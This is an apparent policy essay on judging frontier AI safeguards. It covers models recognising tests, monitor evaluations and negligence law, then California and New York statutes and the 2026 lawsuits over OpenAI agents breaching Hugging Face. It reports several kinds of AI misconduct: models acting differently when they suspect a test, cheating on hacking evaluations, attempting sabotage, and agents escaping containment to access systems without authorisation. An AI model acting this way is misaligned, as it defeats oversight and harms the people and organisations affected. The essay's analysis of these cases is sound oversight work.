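Tests of safeguards are weakest when the danger comes from the model itself, for example if it sabotages its developer's work or breaks into systems without being told to. Developers train models to behave well, but the Frontier Model Forum says the field lacks reliable ways to assess whether this training has worked. A model may have learned the goal its developers intended or a different one that happened to score well in training, and its behavior can look the same in either case until circumstances change.

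Developers therefore add protections that should work even if the training has failed. Monitors check the model's actions and flag anything suspicious. Sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments, limit what the model can reach, and a person may have to approve risky steps. Evaluators can test a monitor by having a model attempt sabotage and counting how often the monitor catches it. But even a weak monitor can score well if the sabotage is easy to spot. AISI published a case study in November 2026 showing that the choice of attack strategy in such tests can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

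Experts also have no figure like the number of attempts a year for estimating how often a model will misbehave. They can at least argue about how many terrorists there are and how patient they might be, but they must estimate a model's misbehavior mainly from how it has behaved so far. Much of that record comes from tests, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

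### When the model recognises the test

Such evidence is only useful if a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the claim that it does. In May 2025 they defended this partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The claim became harder to defend in April 2026, when AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in a sandbox identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite measures to prevent this.

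*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how safely models act in conversation and when controlling simulated robots. On hazardous tasks where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, the reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer episodes of robot control. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

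If suspicion caused that whole gap, and arose in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be 36% when the true rate was 39%. That error would matter less than many others in this field. But suspicion may not be the cause, because an obviously staged danger could prompt both suspicion and caution. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but guessed that it was probably meant to pour the chemical, and poured it.

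That guess fits the argument in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) that what a model thinks a test measures matters more than how often it notices that it is being tested. A model that believes the test measures ability may comply with a harmful request to do well. The test would then overstate the danger, so anyone judging the safeguards cannot assume that every result makes the model look safer than it is.

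Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a suspected test can miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) compared four frontier models and found that the reasons they gave did not reliably show what drove their decisions. Researchers can also look for recognition elsewhere, such as in a model's behaviour or internal activity, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied six approaches to open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A company that reports a low rate of "evaluation awareness" therefore tells outsiders little unless it also explains how it measured that rate. The second paper recommends rewriting tests to resemble ordinary use and varying their format.

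The problem is worst when a newer model appears to behave better. In October 2026 AISI replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Results like these cannot show whether training improved the models' behavior or the models became better at spotting tests.

Evidence about misuse filters is less affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested. A classifier that screens biology questions is a separate program from the model, and if a red team extracts a dangerous answer, the finding holds whether or not the model suspected a test. Test recognition most weakens claims about a model's own character, which were already the hardest to support.

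### Who supplies the limit

Testers can now measure fairly well how often a model refuses a fixed set of questions, how many ordinary users a filter blocks, and how long experts need to defeat it. Estimating risk from these results is harder. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its 2025 paper that red teams can quantify how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures how filters for biology assistants affect both useful and risky answers, but states that its scores are proxies and do not measure any reduction in biological risk. Experts still have to use their judgement to estimate the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they would do.

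Better data could narrow those estimates, but it would not supply the acceptance criterion. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer sets T by putting a number on the risk levels in its own safety framework. GovAI's report proposes combining test results into "safeguard levels", which would make it much easier to compare companies, though someone would still have to decide which level a given model needs. Tests also can't determine how many legitimate scientists a developer may turn away to stop one more dangerous request.

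A precise threshold can ignore how serious the harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' documents, quotes one developer's rule that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Anyone with the right access could check whether the model meets this rule. But a model that answers 4% of these queries passes whether its answers help someone commit a minor crime or cause a pandemic.

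## Reasonable care as a test applied by courts, from 2024

When a developer is sued for negligence in the United States after a disaster, a jury usually decides whether it took reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable party would have taken in its place. The developer does not set this standard, which is much older than AI and applies to AI companies without any new law. In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York tried to turn it into a specific duty for frontier developers, but neither duty survived. In 2026, plaintiffs began suing over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly on grounds other than negligence.

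### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies in the confusion. To win a negligence case against the developer, the patient's family would have to prove four things.

The family must first show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. People generally have a duty to avoid creating foreseeable dangers for others, but courts are more hesitant to find one when a criminal directly caused the harm. Next, the family must prove a breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. To prove causation, they must show that better safeguards would probably have prevented the death, and that this kind of attack was a foreseeable result of not having them. Finally, they must show a harm that the law compensates. A near miss does not count, and courts often reject claims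 for purely financial losses.

Whether safeguards were adequate is mainly a question about breach. The best-known way to answer it comes from Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. On Hand's account, a defendant owes a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

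B < P × L

Since most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, P here has to be the reduction in probability. Take an invented developer that is considering a $200 million safeguard against a $50 billion harm. If the safeguard would cut the chance of the harm from 1% to 0.4%, the expected saving is

(0.01 − 0.004) × $50 billion = $300 million.

That is more than the safeguard costs, so reasonable care requires the developer to use it. If the starting chance is only 0.1% and the safeguard cuts it to 0.04%, the expected saving is $30 million, and the developer may leave the safeguard out. The safeguard removes 60% of the risk in both cases, but it is required only when the starting chance is above about 0.67%, or 1 in 150.

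Nobody has measured that probability for a frontier model, and honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to change the outcome of the case in this example.

The formula also tests only whether a further safeguard is worth its cost, not whether the model is safe enough. The developer that buys the safeguard still leaves a 0.4% chance of disaster, which is an expected loss of $200 million. If no further safeguard is worth its cost, the developer has taken reasonable care, but a regulator with a fixed limit of 0.1% would still stop the release. A court could address the remaining risk by treating delay as another precaution. The burden would then be what the company and its users lose by waiting, and someone would have to put a value on that too. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, because judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have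 done.

### California's attempt to write the test into a statute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against such harms. Under a separate clause, even a developer who had taken that care could not have released the model if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

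In June 2024, the bill required a developer's safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). By August the standard was reasonable care, so the developer's main duty was to take adequate precautions rather than to be confident of the result. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, and that it did not require anyone to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

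The final bill listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks

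Only the second of these is about whether a developer followed its own protocol, so following it would have helped in court without settling the case. Each year a senior officer would also have had to put the company's own doubts about the protocol on record, by signing a statement to the Attorney General that assessed the risk that it might be insufficient even if followed.

The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than models covered by the bill. A developer could not have used this exclusion to excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's frontier model gave the same one. Arguments about marginal risk in the companies' own frameworks often rely on that comparison.

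Under the bill, only the Attorney General could have sued over safeguards. The main fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations, but they required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without showing either. A judge might therefore have had to rule on a model's safeguards before anyone was hurt.

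Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned a report from AI experts to guide state policy (San Francisco Public Press, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The law California passed the following year contains no comparable duty of care.

### New York's "unreasonable risk" clause

New York came closer when its Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, but only after the Legislature agreed to change it. In her view, the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

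The changes Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the duties that apply from January 2027. Developers must publish information about their models, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework.

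Hochul had a point about specificity, since "unreasonable risk" gives a developer no number to aim for. Negligence law is just as vague for every other business, but most have generations of verdicts showing what the words mean in their trade, while frontier developers have none.

### How a court would use a safety framework

Ordinary negligence law still applies in both states. Courts applying it treat what other companies do as evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer with much weaker filters than its competitors would have to explain why.

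Matching competitors' precautions is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about coal barges lost in a storm, Judge Learned Hand's court held the tugs' owner liable because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a device it ought to be using. His reasoning suits frontier AI because a handful of companies in close competition could lower the customary standard by all relaxing their safeguards at once.

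Either side can also use the developer's own framework as evidence. A company that followed it can show that it took the danger seriously and acted on a plan. If the company ignored it, the plaintiff can point to precautions that the company had called necessary. The framework also makes it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

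This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because a precise promise is easier to break, and easier for a plaintiff to prove broken, than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. It also discourages candid internal estimates. In the Hand example, the $200 million safeguard would be compulsory if a company memo put the chance of disaster at 1%, but not if it put the chance at 0.1%, so a company worried about lawsuits might prefer the lower figure or no figure at all. SB 1047 would have partly countered these incentives by counting rigorous investigation in the developer's favour.

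### Causation, hindsight and losses too large to pay

Causation is probably the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove. An attacker may have used several companies' models as well as textbooks. Even if records identify one model, the plaintiff must show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. American civil courts usually require proof that this is more likely than not.

In the Hand example, the safeguard prevents six harms in ten, which is just enough to prove causation with statistics alone. Another $200 million safeguard might cut the chance of the same $50 billion harm from 2% to 1.2%. Its expected savings of $400 million are twice its cost, so reasonable care clearly requires it, but it would prevent only four such harms in ten. Every plaintiff with only statistical evidence would therefore lose, even though the developer had been careless each time. A plaintiff could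 still win with detailed logs showing exactly how the attacker got through. This is one reason it mattered that SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make their models' actions traceable.

Hindsight helps plaintiffs. Jurors learn about a risk only after it has caused harm, and harm that seemed to have a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand can then look obvious. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that use autonomous systems that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. He advises companies to document their risk controls. That is sensible, but records written with a jury in mind may be less candid about what the company doesn't know.

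A developer's limited ability to pay for harm can weaken its financial incentive to take reasonable care. Suppose the developer in the Hand example is worth $20 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm from 1% to 0.4% is worth only $120 million to the company (0.6% of $20 billion). The law requires the developer to spend $200 million on the safeguard, which is more than the company would expect to save.

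Insurance can close that gap in other industries, because an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to demand precautions, but it may not do so for frontier AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) was filed by several nonprofits against the leading developers. It cites a share registration document in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

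### A shield for developers in Illinois

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded a developer from liability for a critical harm if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through certain means such as a biological weapon.

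Recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence because it generally requires showing that the defendant knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Under that standard, a developer that failed to think of an obvious attack would not have been liable.

The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, thresholds and mitigations, and how the developer assessed whether the mitigations worked, but the bill did not require them to work well. Following the protocol was one of four considerations under SB 1047, but under this bill it would have met most of the requirements for a complete defence. A company could have skipped the paperwork for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

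The shield also covered only the largest harms. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people and did little property damage, the victims could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but if it injured 100, they might have none. This has some logic, since the largest claims could bankrupt a company, and protection from them would be a strong reason to publish a protocol and follow it. But the bill would have protected a developer with a weak protocol as much as one with a strong protocol.

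The frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in 2026, with its yearly outside audit, takes a different approach.

### The lawsuits of 2026

In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include negligence, strict liability (which does not depend on carelessness) and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of safety and releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence. The suit does not concern catastrophic risk, so a verdict could show how a jury judges a chatbot's safeguards but not how it would judge a filter against biological weapons.

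The other suits followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to the state of California, about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The claim requires proof of knowledge. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

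LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law rules out what might have been the most natural defense, but it doesn't prove carelessness or knowledge. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors around the same time that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question.

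California itself sued on 16 November, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The suit does not plead negligence, but much of its argument would fit a negligence case. The state alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards that it builds into its public products, tested models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment", and missed weeks of warning signs, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".

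OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In a negligence case, that would be an argument from industry custom, and a court can find that a whole industry's practice falls short of reasonable care, as one did in the 1932 tug case. The spokesman also said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Rijo (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that every allegation was unproven as of 17 November.

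The fines California is seeking from OpenAI may not matter much. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every misled customer would make it far higher. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and asks for orders to stop the practices and remove the nuisance. To write such an order, a judge would have to say what containment and monitoring OpenAI needs, which comes close to setting an outside standard for adequate safeguards.

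OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state still complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the judge to order fuller answers.

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court for a much broader order that would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence (Bot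 Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

The nonprofits argue that no existing safeguards are adequate, because the companies neither understand nor reliably control what they build. They rely heavily on executives' statements, such as Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". If a court used 25% as the probability in Hand's formula, almost any precaution would be justified, including a halt. But an executive's remark in an interview is not a measurement, and it doesn't show how much of that risk a particular company's next model would add.

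Developers can also face lawsuits for being cautious. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. If the users win, companies could find it harder to raise the industry's standard of care by agreement.

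### Deterrence before the harm, judgment after it

The case for letting courts decide whether safeguards are adequate rests on deterrence. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it carelessly causes has a reason to find and fix weak safeguards, and it knows better than any regulator where they are. This approach also doesn't require anyone to write rules for filters that change every few months. Courts can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish, and jurors are independent of the company.

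This argument is good for smaller harms but much weaker for a catastrophe. It depends on someone being able to prove the cause and the defendant being able to pay, and a pandemic might make both impossible. Damages also can't bring back the dead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, looking back at SB 1047, warned that waiting for stronger evidence of danger could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. Lawsuits often take years, and by the time a court rules on a model from 2026, its developer will have replaced it several times.

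Courts can clarify what reasonable care requires before a large accident if smaller ones reach them first. Runaway agents have already caused small accidents, and developers may learn from the suits over Hugging Face what courts expect of a testing environment while the damage is still modest. But a failed attempt to make a biological weapon with a model's help may leave no victim who can sue, so courts might not assess the filters meant to prevent such attacks until one has succeeded.

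Injunctions are the main way for a court to act sooner, and SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek one because of inadequate safeguards alone. California is now asking for something similar under older laws, but it could do so only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

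## California and New York require a description of safeguards, 2025 to 2026

After the veto of SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care, California's lawmakers passed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish an explanation of how they decide on safeguards, and to follow it. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act along similar lines in March 2026.

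### "Describes how"

Under the main duty, in section 22757.12, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters. These matters include applying mitigations when tests reveal a dangerous capability, and reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before release or extensive in-house use.

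California's statute uses the word "adequacy", but only in requiring a developer to describe how it approaches reviewing the adequacy of its mitigations. The act defines twelve terms, including "deploy" and "property", but not "adequacy" or "mitigation". Two companies could both describe their approach as the act requires, even if one calls its safeguards adequate when they bring the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million a year and the other does so when its chief executive is comfortable with them.

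The same wording weakens the clauses on outside checks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess whether its mitigations work, so a developer that uses none could apparently comply by saying so. The report that comes with each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers will at least learn if there were none. But the developer may publish that report on launch day, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release.

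Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. They must review them every year, and after a material change they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve that justification. On one reading, a company could lower its standard, release a model under the new standard the next day and publish the change a few weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, and the text does not clearly say which reading is correct.

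### What the attorney general can sue over

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, through a civil suit for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe it is. There are four grounds:

- failing to publish or submit a required document, or producing one that does not meet the act's requirements
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether it follows its framework
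- breaking its own framework

Releasing a model with weak safeguards is not on the list, and no official can approve or stop a release. A developer does not have to give anyone the full evidence behind its judgement. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from in-house use, but it cannot reject a summary. From 2027 the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who is covered but not how safe their models should be.

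The fines are also modest. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach could cost more.

Because the duty is to publish a "compliant" document, the attorney general has a little more room to act, and could argue that an empty account of adequacy describes nothing and so does not comply. That argument might work against a framework whose only statement on the subject is "management will review mitigations", but it would be much harder to use against a long, detailed account of a bad procedure.

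### A weak framework, fully followed

A hypothetical developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and adds no filters. Under its framework, the head of product reads the test results in the week before launch and decides whether the safeguards are adequate "in light of the benefits". The company discloses in the framework that it uses no outside testers. In tests before one launch, the safeguards stop 60% of serious attempts at misuse. The head of product reviews the results and finds the safeguards adequate, and the company publishes an accurate summary.

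With the figures from the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 attempts a year would get past the safeguards. If 1 in 200 of those caused the harm, the residual risk would be two expected events a year. The attorney general would still have no obvious claim under SB 53, because the company published its framework, followed it, told the truth and has had no incident to report. If one of those events then happened, the company would have 15 days to report it.

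Suppose a competitor promises in its framework that its safeguards will stop 98% of attempts, but a faulty setting means they stop only 97%. Its residual risk is 0.15 events a year, less than a tenth of the first company's. But only the competitor faces a fine, because it has broken its framework.

This follows from tying the penalty to the company's own promise. A journalist or customer who saw both figures could still easily tell which company was more careful, but the law does not guarantee that they will see them. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but the law does not require those summaries to contain any particular measurements. The developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

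### Honest mistakes and "due care"

The ban on false statements exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company wrongly announces that its filters cover all its traffic. If it had checked its systems properly and missed an obscure fault, the exception would probably protect it. If it sincerely believed the claim but had never checked, it would have acted in good faith but would have a weak case that the claim was reasonable, and the exception requires both. A lapse like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms could raise the question of whether the exception applies.

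The exception applies only to statements. A developer that breaks its framework by accident has still broken it, but the violation may be less severe and the fine smaller.

This part of the act probably comes closest to having an outsider judge whether safeguards are adequate. If a developer declared that its safeguards had reduced the risk of a biological attack to a low level, and the state sued over that claim, a court would have to examine the evidence for it. The court would decide whether the claim was materially false and, if so, whether it had been reasonable to make. It would not decide whether the risk was acceptable, but much of the evidence would be the same. A company can avoid this scrutiny by publishing test results and drawing fewer conclusions from them.

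In the findings that open SB 53, the Legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. The act attaches no penalty to that statement. Courts can use findings to interpret a law, and they must read SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. But the purpose named in that instruction is "to create more transparency", so a judge would have to stretch the finding considerably to turn it into a legal duty.

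The finding may be more useful to someone suing for negligence. SB 53 leaves developers' other legal duties in place, so the hypothetical company with the 60% safeguards could comply fully with the act and still lose a negligence case after a disaster. The victims' lawyers could cite the finding to show that the Legislature expected more care as the danger increased.

### New York's office and its rules

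New York also relies on published frameworks, but it adds an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one had occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

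The larger difference is that New York's office can make rules. California gave its Office of Emergency Services only a narrow rulemaking power, to let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. New York's rules could in principle do more, and the department has experience writing detailed requirements. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation set specific requirements for banks and insurers, including regular penetration testing and a yearly certification of compliance.

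A disclosure rule looks like the safest way for the office to try to address whether safeguards are adequate. The office might require every framework to state an acceptance criterion, estimate the residual risk and summarise the evidence for both. The hypothetical developer could still release its model, but it would have to calculate the figure of two expected events a year and publish it with its reasons for accepting that risk.

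A rule that set the limit itself would be much harder to defend in court. New York's courts do not let agencies make basic policy choices that belong to the Legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. The history of the RAISE Act would weaken the office's case even more, because the Legislature took out the "unreasonable risk" ban, and a developer challenging a numerical limit would argue that the office was putting it back.

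The act's duties apply only from January 2027, so New York has had no breaches to punish.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described it as the first launch the company was treating as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but activated the associated safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that these included safety training, automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced capabilities.

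According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework also called for protections against a model's own misconduct when the model reached High in cybersecurity. These protections were meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

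OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

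The two sides also disagreed about the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

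The dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept its promise, which depended on what it had promised and whether the model had the abilities that would bring the promise into effect. The complaint did not depend on whether OpenAI's monitoring and access limits were strong enough to stop hackers from using the model. If the Midas Project was right, the company owed a fine and had to follow the clause or rewrite it, but if OpenAI was right, the clause did not apply. The public would not have learned from either outcome whether the model was safe enough to release.

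OpenAI's explanation may be correct, but its timing makes it less convincing. OpenAI could have clarified the rule it found ambiguous before the rule mattered, but it did so in a document published with the release. The case also shows why it is hard for outsiders to establish even a clear breach of a promise that depends on whether a model has a certain capability. The company's own experts decide whether the model has it, using tests the company admits are indirect.

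The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, the office had announced no action on the complaint.

A similar complaint might now be harder to bring. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California law, so it could argue that promises found only in its Preparedness Framework are voluntary and that breaking them carries no penalty under SB 53. The state could reply that the Preparedness Framework also seems to fit the act's broad definition of a frontier AI framework, which covers documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

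### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

California was still building its capacity to enforce AI law when the complaint arrived. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme. His office was then investigating the developer xAI over sexually explicit images made without people's consent, a matter unrelated to catastrophic risk.

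OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office reported both steps in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and added that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued in November, but the cover page of his complaint cites two older laws and not SB 53.

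Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, considered this a mistake. The act's definition of a critical safety incident explains much of the gap. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale the act calls catastrophic. An incident can also qualify without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A lawyer might be able to argue, with difficulty, that this clause covers some of the escapes from OpenAI's testing environment.

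Other reported incidents fall into the same gap. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs list unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. All three are alarming, but none, as described, involved an injury.

The older Unfair Competition Law also allows a court to order changes, while SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaches its framework or publishes a false statement. A claim of unfair competition can rest on the breach of another statute, so the state might be able to use SB 53 in a case like this one. Two of the state's allegations, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored its own policies, closely resemble grounds for suing under SB 53.

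Even following a framework might not have prevented the attack. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar groups have testified to Congress that many frontier developers contain models during tests mainly by relying on other AI systems to watch them or on written instructions to restrain them. A company could describe that arrangement in its framework, follow it exactly and comply with SB 53.

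In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors who would struggle to afford them, but might still be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups unless legislators lowered it.

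A duty to monitor would go further than a duty to describe monitoring, because it would require a particular safeguard to exist. But a developer whose monitor missed most break-ins could still claim to have complied, unless the law also set a standard for catching them.

### Trust, with some verification

Defenders of this kind of law include John Bailey, in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026), and the Carnegie Endowment, in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). The case for it is that the science is still unsettled, so a number written into law in 2025 might have been wrong within months. The state therefore trusts developers, who know their models best, to write the plan. It uses publication, incident reports, whistleblower protections and penalties for lying to check that they carry it out.

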